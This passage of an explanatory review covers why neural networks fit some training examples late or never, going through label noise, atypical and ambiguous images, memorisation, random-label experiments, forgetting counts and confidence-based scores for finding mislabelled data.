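# Training examples that neural networks fit late or never: memorisation, generalisation and the causes of difficulty

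## What it means for a training example to be fitted late

A neural network learning to classify images gets most of its training images right early in training, some only near the end, and a few never. Researchers care about the late ones because wrong labels are concentrated among them, as are rare but valid cases that a good classifier should handle. As D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, the usual remedy for a wrong label is to remove it or give it less weight, while for a rare case it is to collect more like it.

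### How a network trains

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Given an image, it outputs a probability for each possible class, and its prediction is the class with the highest probability. A training set is a list of examples, each an input paired with an assigned label. The network fits an example when its current prediction matches the assigned label, even if that label is wrong.

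Training starts from random weights. At each step a program draws a small batch of examples and computes a loss for each, usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network assigns to the given label. A confident correct prediction (*p* = 0.9) costs about 0.1, and a confident mistake (*p* = 0.01) costs about 4.6. The program then works out the gradient, which is the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a little the opposite way:

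new weights = old weights − learning rate × average gradient over the batch

This is stochastic gradient descent. Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022) note in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* that training examples affect one another only through the average in the formula. Each step is based on several images, and it can lower the loss on one while raising it on another.

An epoch is one pass through the training set. A run is one complete training from scratch, and its seed is the random number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. Two runs with different seeds use the same images but end with different weights, and the resulting networks sometimes make different predictions for particular images.

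Training accuracy is the share of training examples that a network fits. Test accuracy is the share of examples kept out of training that it gets right, and a network with high test accuracy generalises. Feldman (2019) writes in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that modern networks typically reach 95–100% training accuracy, even where test accuracy is often only 50–80%. Smaller networks leave more training examples unfitted. The baseline network in *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) reached 76.64% training accuracy and 63.38% test accuracy on the CIFAR-100 dataset, so it got almost a quarter of its training images wrong.

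Most of the evidence comes from four image datasets:

- MNIST: 60,000 small greyscale training images of handwritten digits, by far the easiest of the four.
- CIFAR-10: 50,000 colour training photographs, 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as bird, truck and airplane.
- CIFAR-100: as many photographs of the same size, in 100 finer classes, which leaves only 500 per class.
- ImageNet: about 1.28 million larger training photographs in 1,000 classes.

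### Four things that "late" can mean

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) checked which examples networks consistently misclassified after a single epoch. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) recorded whether the network classified each image correctly every time it appeared in a batch throughout training. They called a change from wrong to right a learning event and a change from right to wrong a forgetting event. Their records show when the network first classified an image correctly and how many times it later forgot it. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) instead used the point in training after which the network's prediction for an image never changes again.

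These measures can disagree badly. Take four imaginary images in a run of 200 epochs:

| Image | After epoch 1 | First fitted | Forgetting events | Fitted for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | epoch 2 | 0 | epoch 2 |
| B | right | epoch 1 | 14 | epoch 171 |
| C | wrong | epoch 150 | 0 | epoch 150 |
| D | wrong | never | 0 | never |

The results after one epoch misleadingly make A look hard and B look easy. B and C are late-fitted, since the network fits them, or fits them for good, only near the end. D is never fitted. It has no forgetting events because the network never got it right, so a count of forgetting events alone would group it with the easiest images in the dataset. To avoid this, Toneva and colleagues ranked never-learnt examples as though the network had forgotten them infinitely often.

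In real data the measures partly agree. In Toneva and colleagues' runs, the rank correlation between when an example was first fitted and how often it was forgotten was 0.56, where 1 would mean the same order. Networks first get many images right within three or four presentations but later forget them, as with B.

### Late in which recipe?

An epoch number means little without the total length of training. D'souza and colleagues trained for 60 epochs and Toneva and colleagues for 200, so epoch 55 is near the end of the first run but only about a quarter of the way through the second. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) describes a recipe that completes all of training in 3.29 seconds.

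The learning rate can reverse the order in which a network fits patterns. Most training recipes start with a large rate and cut it at set points. In *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, Li, Wei and Ma (2019) added a small patch to CIFAR-10 images that a network could use to predict the label. Networks that started with a small rate memorised the patch at once, while those that started with a large rate did not learn it until the rate was cut. In the simplified two-layer network that the paper analyses mathematically, large, noisy steps keep the network from fitting patterns that need a finely curved boundary between classes, and a smaller rate then lets it fit them. This is a constructed case, and *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?* (2024) observes that such results typically come from specific artificial settings. It still shows that changing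 one setting can move a pattern from first to last while the images and labels stay the same.

When an example is fitted also depends on the size of the network and of the training set. Arpit and colleagues found that networks needed more epochs to reach 100% training accuracy when they had fewer hidden units or more examples to fit. Augmentation also has an effect. It randomly flips and crops images so that the network seldom receives exactly the same pixels twice. In D'souza and colleagues' experiments, it helped networks with unusual images much more than with mislabelled ones.

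Measurements taken only at the end of a very long training run may not show which examples the network fitted late. *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020) compared several difficulty scores on CIFAR-10 and found that they broadly agreed. However, the training loss of a ResNet-18, a common image network, no longer tracked the other scores after 180 epochs, probably because it had fallen to nearly zero on every image.

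An image is fitted late because of how it relates to the other images in the training set, not because of a fixed property of its pixels. Chatterjee and Zielinski picked out ImageNet images that a network reliably learns early and others that it reliably learns late. When they trained a network on one image at a time, the late images took no more steps than the early ones.

When a network fits an example depends on the training recipe, but much of the order in which examples are fitted carries over from one recipe to another. Toneva and colleagues found that their ranking of images hardly changed after epoch 75 of 200. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) reports a consistent learning order across ten training runs that varied the language model (2 to 9 billion parameters) and the sample of training data.

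### What could make an example late

The simplest candidate explanation for late fitting is label noise, meaning a wrong label. D'souza and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a horse labelled "donkey". What the network learns from the other horse photographs makes it less likely to predict "donkey" for this one.

An atypical example has a correct label but resembles few others of its class. *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that the CIFAR images networks were worst at predicting included a "forest" on fire and a "bottle" lying on its side. Both labels are correct, but the networks were trained on few similar images.

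An ambiguous example supports more than one label, so careful people disagree about it. A dark winged shape against a blue sky, 32 pixels across, could be a bird or an airplane. Baldock and colleagues found that networks tend to misclassify CIFAR-10 birds flying against a blue sky as airplanes. Such an image is ambiguous only if people can't make out the bird either. Researchers use the term loosely, however. Baldock and colleagues apply it to images on which networks' predictions waver, including rare kinds of bird that a birdwatcher would name without hesitation.

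Chance is a fourth possible explanation. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 forty times and scored every training image for difficulty in several ways. The scores varied substantially between runs, and generally most for the hard images. Even between two separate averages of five runs each, the median image moved by 1,500 to 5,000 places in a ranking of 50,000, depending on the score. An image fitted late in one run may therefore be late only because of the random seed. Chance does not explain the extreme cases, though. When Toneva and colleagues replaced the real training steps with shuffled ones of similar size, the network forgot an image at most twice, and usually less than once.

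An image can be difficult for several of these reasons at once. Feldman remarks that in most benchmark datasets only relatively atypical examples carry wrong labels. That is plausible, since an annotator is more likely to misname a horse seen from behind in fog than one standing side-on in a field. With the winged silhouette, it is unclear whether "airplane" is a wrong label or one of two defensible ones. A single difficulty score will tend to lump all these cases together. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) shows this for entropy, a measure of how evenly a network spreads its probability over the classes. Entropy stays high for mislabelled images, but it cannot reliably distinguish them from hard images with correct labels. The history of the network's predictions separates the two better, because the network mostly keeps disagreeing with the given label on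 mislabelled images throughout training, but tends to go back and forth on hard, correctly labelled ones.

### Two meanings of memorisation

People often say that a network "memorises" whatever it fits late. The word has two main technical meanings, and neither is simply "fits late".

Arpit and colleagues defined memorisation as the behaviour that networks show when they train on noise, such as random labels, where there is nothing to learn except the individual cases. That describes a whole training run. Feldman gave a definition for the single example, label memorisation: how much the chance that a network predicts an example's label rises when that example is included in the training set. (There are further senses, among them a language model's exact recall of its training text, which *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) lists beside this one.)

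Under Feldman's definition, networks can fit an example without memorising it. Suppose 99 of 100 networks trained with a plain photograph of a school bus label it correctly, and 98 of 100 trained without it also do. The rise is 0.01, and the networks fit the photograph because they trained on other school buses. If the figures for the burning forest are 95 and 10, the rise is 0.85, and the networks have memorised the label. Training accuracy is nearly the same for the two images. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated the rise for every ImageNet training image and found that it was 0.3 or more for about 32% of them. A low value does not prove that an image is easy, because the rise is also zero if networks never fit the image, with or without training on it.

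Late fitting and label memorisation tend to go together. Jiang and colleagues found that how quickly a network learns an example is a good guide to how often networks that were not trained on that example predict its label. But they found this on ordinary image datasets, and the relationship can fail. In the artificial dataset that Li and colleagues analysed, a fifth of the examples contain only a pattern that the network cannot fit until the learning rate drops. Once the network fits the pattern, it labels new examples of the same kind correctly, so it has fitted the training examples late without memorising them one by one.

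Memorising doesn't have to harm accuracy on new data either. Jiang and colleagues compare it with learning English verbs: a child has to memorise "went", but this doesn't stop the child from forming "kicked" by the regular rule. Feldman argues that memorising can even help. Many classes have a long tail of rare subtypes, some of which appear only once in a dataset. If the network memorises that one example, it may classify the next example of the subtype correctly. Other lone examples are outliers whose kind won't appear again, but there is no way to tell in advance which are which, so the network has to memorise both to get the benefit. In Feldman and Zhang's ImageNet experiments, removing the most memorised 32% of training images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with about 2.6 points when the same number were removed at random.

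The benefit depends on the labels being mostly right. If a mislabelled image belongs to a common kind, the model can learn the correct label from other images of that kind. Feldman notes that memorising the wrong label is then unnecessary and can do harm. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds that memorising many wrong labels may lower the accuracy of the whole model.

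## What networks trained on random labels showed

How many wrong labels a network can memorise became clear when Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a class drawn at random. A photograph of a dog might now carry the label "airplane", and the next dog "truck". The random labels stayed the same from epoch to epoch, so a network could learn them case by case, but no rule linked them to the images. The networks fitted nearly all of them anyway. These are the accuracies, in per cent, without augmentation:

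| Network | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. A perceptron feeds every pixel into each of the small calculations, called units, that make up its first layer. After training on random labels, the networks classified about 10% of new images correctly, the same as guessing among ten classes, so nothing they had learnt from those labels helped them with new images. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

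Training on random labels took longer than training on the true labels, but only by a small constant factor. The loss took a while to start falling, then fell quickly. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, but took longer when more of the labels were random.

Networks of this size have more than enough weights for the job. Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2*n* + *d* weights can produce any chosen outputs for *n* different inputs of *d* numbers each. The proof builds the network directly:

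1. Use *d* weights to turn each image into a single number, chosen so that no two images get the same one, and line the images up in order.
2. Give each image its own hidden unit, with a threshold just below that image's number. A unit outputs zero for anything below its threshold.
3. The first image now activates only the first unit, the second image only the first two, and so on. Set the first unit's output weight to give the first image its label. Then set the second unit's to give the second image its label, which leaves the first image unaffected, and carry on to the end of the line.

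For CIFAR-10, with images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, this comes to about 102,000 weights. The smallest network in the table has 1.2 million. The network in the proof is a lookup table with one unit per image. Gradient descent won't necessarily find a similar network, but in the experiments it did find some way to fit random labels.

This result conflicted with the usual explanation for good test accuracy at the time, which was that a learning method can produce only fairly simple functions. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, a 2026 paper that still treats the result as central, points out that if this explanation were right, random labels should have led to high training error, and they didn't. The result also has a more practical consequence for late-fitted examples. A network can end up fitting a wrong label as completely as a right one, so final training accuracy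 can't distinguish the two, and any difference has to appear earlier in training.

### A hundred runs of one epoch

Arpit and colleagues asked whether networks also memorise real data by brute force. If a network stored each example separately, like a lookup table, no example should be much harder to fit than another. If it learned shared patterns instead, it should first fit the images that follow those patterns.

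They trained a perceptron for one epoch, 100 times, with a new seed each time, and recorded how often it got each of 1,000 examples wrong. They did this for real data, for random inputs (noise in place of the images) and for random labels on real images. *Deep Nets Don't Learn via Memorization*, an earlier version of the study by Krueger, Ballas and colleagues, identifies the real data as CIFAR-10. On real data, the network consistently got many examples right and others wrong. With random inputs or random labels, error rates varied much less between examples.

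Some spread would appear by luck alone. Suppose every example had the same 90% chance of being right after one epoch. The number of correct runs out of 100 would then follow a binomial distribution, like the number of heads from a biased coin:

mean = 100 × 0.9 = 90

standard deviation = √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3

Among 1,000 such examples, the unluckiest would typically still be right in 79 or 80 runs. An example that was right in only 40 would be almost 17 standard deviations below the mean, which has a probability of less than one in 10³³. The chance of being right 100 times out of 100 is about 0.00003, so even one perfect record among the 1,000 would be unlikely. Bad runs don't explain repeated errors on one image either, because a bad run lowers accuracy in general and would not single out the same image every time.

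Arpit and colleagues made this comparison for noise images by drawing 1,000 values from a binomial distribution with 100 trials and the images' average success rate. The resulting curve nearly matched the observed one. The noise images were about equally hard, while the real images clearly varied in difficulty.

The test rules out chance as the explanation for the extreme real examples, but it doesn't identify the cause. An image misclassified in all 100 runs could be mislabelled, atypical or ambiguous, and Arpit and colleagues did not sort the hard images by cause. They also measured difficulty after only one epoch, whereas their perceptrons normally trained for 1,000. An image misclassified in every run at that point might be classified correctly after the second epoch and every later one, like image A in the earlier table.

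### Random labels are not pure noise

With random labels, the spread between examples was larger than a binomial distribution would produce. Arpit and colleagues concluded that the network was still using shared patterns to some extent. Chance imbalances in the labels could be one source of these patterns. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 airplane photographs, and random labelling gives each of the ten labels to about 500 of them, but not exactly 500. If 530 are labelled "frog", a network that predicts "frog" for airplanes does slightly better than guessing, and that prediction is correct for the same 530 images in every run.

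Later work supports the idea that networks learn something about images from random labels. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), networks trained first on randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images and then on fresh ones. The first stage sometimes made the second easier, but under other conditions it made it harder because the later layers had become too specialised. *Detecting Learning vs Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports that networks can learn, rather than only memorise, even when the inputs are noise.

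Networks trained on random labels find some patterns as well as memorising, so their difference from networks trained on real data is one of degree. This is a reason to prefer the random-input curve for showing what training looks like when all examples are equally hard.

### How much each example affects training

If many images carry the same information, altering one of them should make little difference to what the network learns. Arpit and colleagues tested this with a measure they called loss-sensitivity:

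sensitivity of image *x* at step *t* = sum over pixels of |∂*L*ₜ/∂*x*|

Here *L*ₜ is the average loss after *t* training steps. The derivative measures how that loss would change if a pixel of *x* had been slightly different when the network trained on it. Changing the pixel alters one update to the weights, which alters all the later ones, so the calculation has to go back through all the training up to step *t*. The final figure for each image is an average over steps.

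The experiment used a tiny network, with two layers of 16 units, and 1,000 MNIST digits shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. Only some of the images had high sensitivity when the network was trained on real data, but nearly all of them did when it was trained on random data.

Arpit and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 when all values are equal and approaches 1 when a single member of a large group has everything. Four images with sensitivities of 5, 5, 5 and 5 have a Gini coefficient of 0, and four with 1, 1, 1 and 17 have a coefficient of 0.6. The coefficient was higher for real digits than for random data. A difference remained even when the researchers gave every image its own class, so that the network had to learn to identify all 1,000 individually.

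They also split the sensitivity by class, but the evidence here is less clear. The published paper describes the influence of one class on another as more spread out in real data, and interprets this as a sign of patterns shared between classes. Krueger and colleagues had described sensitivity in real data as more closely tied to class, which seems to be the opposite.

The main result fits the idea that networks rely on shared patterns, but it's weak evidence about examples that are fitted late. Handwritten digits are very uniform, and changing an image's pixels is different from leaving the image out of training. The experiment also didn't test whether the few influential digits were the ones the network fitted late.

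### How long the last example takes

The time a network takes to reach 100% training accuracy is the time it takes to fit the slowest examples, which accuracy after one epoch does not measure. Zhang and colleagues had found that random labels lengthened training only modestly, but they had not varied the size of the dataset. Arpit and colleagues varied it, using perceptrons and replacing different shares of the images with noise.

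Extra examples lengthened training much more when the data contained noise, as one would expect if the network learns patterns from real images. The 40,000th photograph mostly contains patterns the network has already learned, whereas the 40,000th noise image has to be memorised separately. Adding hidden units also stopped helping sooner with real data. However, the noise here was in the inputs, not the labels. When a horse is mislabelled, training on similar, correctly labelled horses makes the network favour a different answer from the one it was given, but a noise image has no similar examples to create this conflict.

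Noise also did less harm to larger networks in some tests. On clean MNIST, a perceptron with 4,096 units per layer came close to the best achievable validation accuracy (accuracy on images held out from training), but with noise examples mixed in, the best result required a larger network. Arpit and colleagues suggest that the extra units let a network fit the noise without disturbing what it has learnt from the real data. They found the same pattern for noise inputs on CIFAR-10, but no relationship between network size and validation accuracy for random labels on that dataset, so the explanation is incomplete. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, a 2021 republication of Zhang and colleagues' random-label paper, cites several later theoretical analyses in which a model far larger than its training set can fit every noisy example and still generalise.

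### Wrong labels come after the main patterns

The most direct evidence on label noise comes from Arpit and colleagues, who corrupted between 20% and 80% of the training data and tracked accuracy and the complexity of the network's function during training.

Their measure of complexity depends on how many images lie close to a boundary between two predicted classes. A network that has memorised many isolated labels needs boundaries that wind around individual images, so more images end up near one. An image *x* counts as a critical sample if there is an altered copy *x̂* that gets a different prediction, with no pixel changed by more than a small amount *r*:

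prediction(*x̂*) ≠ prediction(*x*), with |*x̂* − *x*| ≤ *r* at every pixel

The critical sample ratio is the share of images for which a search finds a slightly altered copy that the network classifies differently. The search takes repeated small steps in a direction that should change the prediction, and adds random noise to avoid getting stuck. For CIFAR-10, the limit on the change to each pixel value, *r*, was 0.3 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, far too little for a person to notice. The search can miss a copy that exists, so the measured ratio is a lower bound.

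On held-out CIFAR-10 images, the ratio was higher for convolutional networks trained on random inputs or random labels than for those trained on real data. In all three cases it rose gradually and then levelled off. *Deep Nets Don't Learn via Memorization* reports a similar contrast in the sharpness of the loss function at the end of training.

When some of the labels were random, validation accuracy on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 peaked before training accuracy was high. Training accuracy then kept climbing while validation accuracy fell and the critical sample ratio rose steeply.

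The network must have been fitting wrong labels in that later stretch. Suppose an experimenter redraws 40% of the labels at random from ten classes. A tenth of the redrawn labels will be right by chance, which leaves 36% of the training set with wrong labels. A network that named every image correctly would then have a training accuracy of 64%. To get above that it has to fit some of the wrong labels, and to reach 100% it has to fit all of them.

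So networks tend to fit wrong labels after they have learnt the main patterns, and a wrong label can cause a network to fit an example late. But the curves are totals over the whole training set, so they don't show how many correctly labelled but unusual images the network was fitting during the same period.

Even if networks fit mislabelled examples late, most late examples may still have correct labels. If 1% of the labels in a dataset of 50,000 images were wrong, and all 500 mislabelled images were among the last 5,000 fitted, 90% of those late images would still be correctly labelled. Human labelling errors may also be easier to fit than random labels, because annotators tend to confuse similar classes, such as wolves and huskies, rather than unrelated ones.

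Zhang and colleagues saw no gain from stopping early on CIFAR-10 with its original labels, so fitting the last images did no visible harm. On ImageNet, also with the original labels, a network trained without regularisation peaked at 63.16% test accuracy and finished at 59.80%. Wrong labels could account for some of that fall, but so could other kinds of overfitting. The CIFAR-10 result suggests that late fitting is not harmful in itself, and that the large number of wrong labels caused the sharp decline on the corrupted datasets.

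### Can training block memorisation without harming learning?

Regularisation is any change to training meant to stop a network from fitting quirks of its training set. For example, weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, and dropout switches off a random share of the units at each step. If networks fit real data through shared patterns, some form of regularisation might limit memorisation without affecting how they learn those patterns.

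Arpit and colleagues tried six kinds on CIFAR-10:

- dropout, at rates up to 0.9
- dropout applied to the input pixels, also up to 0.9
- random noise added to the input
- random noise added to the hidden units
- weight decay
- dropout combined with adversarial training, which adds images altered so as to change the network's prediction

For each kind and strength of regularisation, the researchers trained one network on the real labels and another on random labels. They then compared training accuracy on the random labels with the best validation accuracy on the real ones. Dropout could greatly reduce training accuracy on the random labels with little effect on validation accuracy on the real ones, and combining it with adversarial training worked especially well. *Detecting Learning vs Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* also reports that dropout reduces memorisation.

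This is slightly at odds with the results of Zhang and colleagues, whose ImageNet network still fitted 91.18% of random labels with both dropout and weight decay. But their small AlexNet failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10 once they added weight decay. How much regularisation hinders fitting random labels evidently depends on its type and strength and on the network. Their main claim, however, was that regularisation can't be the basic reason networks generalise, because networks can generalise well without it.

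The more serious disagreement is over whether the dropout result shows that learning doesn't require memorisation. Feldman and Zhang (Chiyuan Zhang also led the random-label study) reject that conclusion, because even the regularised networks memorised a significant fraction of the random labels and fitted the real training data nearly perfectly.

A network can still memorise a great deal when dropout supposedly prevents it from memorising. Label memorisation is the increase in the probability that a network predicts an image's label when that image is included in training. Suppose dropout cuts training accuracy on random labels to 60%. A network that had not trained on a given image would guess its random label about 10% of the time, so including an image raises the probability by about 0.5 on average.

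Feldman also points out that mean label memorisation, averaged over possible training sets, equals the gap between training and test accuracy. In Arpit and colleagues' experiments, almost all the regularised networks had near-perfect training accuracy on real labels and a test accuracy of at most 78%, which implies an average memorisation of about 0.22 or more. Only two methods, masking input pixels and adding noise to them, kept training accuracy down to around 97%. With those two, validation accuracy did fall as the network's ability to fit random labels fell, as Feldman's theory predicts.

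That last observation is suggestive at best, because both methods behind it degrade the images as well as hindering memorisation. The loss of accuracy may simply come from the poorer images. The argument from the gap between training and test accuracy is much stronger. A network that gets nearly all its training images right and more than a fifth of its test images wrong must be fitting many training labels that it could not have predicted from the other images.

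Feldman also cites results for differential privacy, a family of methods that prevent memorisation by mathematically limiting how much any one example can affect the trained model. In one comparison, training with differential privacy lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST, and from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, a harder dataset of house numbers. These methods add noise to the learning process, so some of the drop in accuracy may be unrelated to memorisation.

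The objection succeeds against the strong claim in the title of the earlier version, *Deep Nets Don't Learn via Memorization*. It is weaker against the published paper, where Arpit and colleagues conclude that networks use patterns first and that regularisation can slow the memorising of noise. Both positions can be true, because fitting random labels takes much more memorisation than fitting real ones. A network has to memorise nearly 50,000 unrelated labels to fit a fully random CIFAR-10, but to fit the real dataset it only has to memorise the labels that the rest of the data does not predict. Enough dropout to stop a network from fitting the random labels may therefore still let it memorise what it needs to fit the real ones.

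## Tracking each example through repeated training runs

Accuracy curves for a whole training set show how many examples a network has fitted, but not which ones. To find the examples fitted late, researchers record whether the network fits each example as training proceeds. They then repeat the training with new random seeds to check whether the same examples are fitted late again.

### Keeping the histories

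A program can collect these histories during ordinary training, because the network has to make a prediction for every image in a batch before it can compute the loss. Toneva and colleagues added three operations for each image:

1. Check whether the prediction matches the given label.
2. Compare this result with the stored result from the image's previous presentation. If it has gone from right to wrong, add one to the image's forgetting count.
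3. Store the new result.

The program then updates the weights and moves on to the next batch. This method adds almost no computation to training, but it misses cases where the network forgets an image and relearns it between two presentations, so the count is a lower bound. It also tests images at different points in the epoch, and on randomly cropped or flipped copies if training uses augmentation. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, instead paused after every epoch and tested the network on the whole training set, without augmentation. That takes an extra pass through the data, but it tests every image with the same weights.

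An example's history in a single training run depends on both the example and chance. Researchers therefore train several networks, average each example's scores across them, and compare how much the averages vary between examples with how much they would vary by chance. Arpit and colleagues did this with their 100 one-epoch runs.

Comparisons between runs are easy to get wrong. In an earlier version of their study, Daga and Ramu matched images by their position in the training list, although each seed had also changed which images were in the list. The correlations between runs were 0.00 to 0.14, so they concluded that forgetting was not reproducible. When they matched the images by file name, the same runs gave correlations of 0.35 to 0.53. They now recommend first comparing a run with itself, which should give a correlation of exactly 1.

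### Four histories

Suppose the network trains on four images six times each. In the table, 1 stands for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the network gives the image's label a probability of 0.8 when its prediction is right and 0.2 when it is wrong.

| History | First learning event | Learnt for good | Forgetting events | Share correct | Mean confidence | Variability |
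|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 011111 | 2nd | 2nd | 0 | 5/6 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| 010101 | 2nd | 6th | 2 | 3/6 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 000001 | 6th | 6th | 0 | 1/6 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 000000 | never | never | 0, ranked as infinite | 0/6 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

An example is "learnt for good" at the earliest presentation from which every prediction is right. Papers also call this presentation the "iteration learned". For 010101 it is provisional, because the network might well have been wrong at a seventh presentation.

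Toneva and colleagues call an image unforgettable if the network learns it at some point and never gets it wrong afterwards. By that definition 000001 is unforgettable, although the network learnt it as late as possible and had no chance to forget it. The forgetting count is zero for both 000001 and 011111, and it ranks 010101 as harder than either. Without the researchers' rule for never-learnt images, 000000 would also have a count of zero.

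A high forgetting count for an example doesn't mean that the network learnt it late. A study that ranks images by forgetting to find the late ones will miss some that the network learnt at the very end of training and include some that it first got right almost immediately.

### Confidence and variability

A record of right and wrong answers is crude: the network may have given the label a probability of 51% or 99%, and both count as 1. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, used the probabilities themselves. If *p*ₑ is the probability that the model gives to an example's label after epoch *e*, and there are *E* epochs, then:

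mean confidence *μ* = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*_E) / *E*

variability = √( [(*p*₁ − *μ*)² + … + (*p*_E − *μ*)²] / *E* )

The researchers took RoBERTa-large, a language model already trained on a large body of general text, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on four datasets. One was WinoGrande, where the task is to choose which of two names or nouns fills a gap in a sentence. Another was SNLI, where the task is to decide how two sentences relate logically.

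They then plotted every example by its two scores. Most had high confidence and low variability, and the paper calls these easy to learn. A smaller group, which it calls hard to learn, had low confidence and low variability, meaning that the model gave the labelled answer a low probability throughout training. In one of these, from WinoGrande, Jason ended up deep in debt, unlike Joel, because one of them managed his fortune poorly, and the task is to identify which one. The dataset gives the answer as Joel, but it is clearly Jason.

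The paper calls high-variability examples "ambiguous" because the model's predictions for them change, whether or not people disagree about the label. Swayamdipta and colleagues checked for human disagreement on part of SNLI, where five annotators had labelled each example. Agreement between annotators was closely related to the model's mean confidence, and among examples with the same confidence, variability gave little further information about agreement. Examples that people disagree about are therefore more likely to be among those with low confidence, along with mislabelled examples.

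Variability also does not depend on the order of events. A history of 000111 would have the same mean confidence (0.50) and variability (0.30) as 010101, even though the network never forgot the first image after learning it, but forgot the second twice. It is therefore worth recording the forgetting count as well as variability.

To test whether low confidence picks out wrong labels, the researchers flipped 1% of WinoGrande's labels and trained the model again. Its confidence in the flipped examples fell, and for some of them it also became more variable. A simple classifier that used only mean confidence separated flipped from unflipped examples perfectly. One that used only variability scored 70% on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms.

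Real errors are probably harder to find than these artificial ones, because the researchers flipped the labels of examples that the model found easy, whereas annotators are more likely to slip on unclear ones. When they applied the classifier to the original labels, it flagged 31 of about 40,000 WinoGrande examples and about 15,000 of 500,000 in SNLI. Two of the researchers then relabelled a sample without knowing the original labels. They judged 67% of the flagged WinoGrande examples to be mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the others. For SNLI the figures were 76% and 4%. Low confidence is a good sign that something is wrong with an example, but these figures count mislabelled and ambiguous examples together, and only the mislabelled ones need a new label.

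### Which images do networks forget?

Toneva and colleagues found that 15,628 CIFAR-10 images, or 31.3% of the training set, were unforgettable in all five runs. Forgetting an image once in any run disqualifies it, so more runs could only lower the share. They report shares of 91.7% for MNIST and 7.6% for CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10.

The unforgettable CIFAR-10 images tend to show the obvious features of their class, such as a plane in a clear sky. Those that the network forgot most often tend to look unusual, such as a truck against a brown background. Toneva and colleagues also measured how far the score for the correct class fell below the highest score for any other class when the network forgot an image. Images that the network forgot more often had larger gaps on average, with a rank correlation of 0.74, so small fluctuations around the boundary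 between two classes don't fully explain frequent forgetting.

Another of their experiments suggests why the network never forgets some images. They took 5,000 images that the network had never forgotten and 5,000 that it had, and trained a network on the two groups alternately, for 20 epochs at a time. When it trained only on the forgettable images, its accuracy on the unforgettable ones hardly fell, but when it trained only on the unforgettable images, it forgot many of the forgettable ones. The forgettable images evidently contain most of the patterns needed for the unforgettable ones, but not the other way round.

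The network can also make an image forgettable. Toneva and colleagues rearranged the pixels of every MNIST digit in the same random way. This left the labels correct and made no digit rarer, but it scattered the patterns among neighbouring pixels that convolutional networks rely on. The share of unforgettable digits fell from 91.7% to 75.3%, which means nearly 10,000 more digits became forgettable.

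Forgetting counts were similar across training runs, which suggests that they are not due to chance. Across ten seeds, the counts from pairs of runs had an average correlation of 0.892, and when the researchers split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' totals had a correlation of 0.976. This is better evidence than their control with shuffled updates, in which the network forgot no image more than twice. The control rules out random drift in the weights as an explanation for high counts, but it is a fairly weak test because a network that drifts at random presumably gets few images right, so it has few to forget.

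### Wrong labels and other causes of forgetting

Toneva and colleagues also changed 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random and tracked forgetting in both the mislabelled and the unchanged images. None of the mislabelled images was unforgettable, and the images with the highest forgetting counts were mislabelled. The same images had much lower counts with their original labels, so the wrong labels must have caused the extra forgetting.

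The researchers then left the labels unchanged and added heavy random noise to 20% of the images. The distribution of forgetting counts looked much like the one for wrong labels. It is therefore impossible to tell from a high count whether the problem is the label or the image.

A third cause appears in CIFAR-100, whose training set unintentionally contains copies of the same image under different labels. Toneva and colleagues found that the 36 images their network forgot most often were all such copies. One picture is labelled both "girl" and "baby", another is both "mouse" and "shrew", and of two "oak" pictures, one is also labelled "willow" and the other "maple". A network gives identical inputs identical predictions, so it can fit at most one of the two copies at a time. Each time it switches from "girl" to "baby", it forgets one copy and learns the other. (Augmentation complicates this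 slightly, because the copies may be cropped differently.) Neither label for the girl is obviously wrong, so these are ambiguous examples, even though they top a list that one might have used to look for labelling errors.

### Do different networks learn in the same order?

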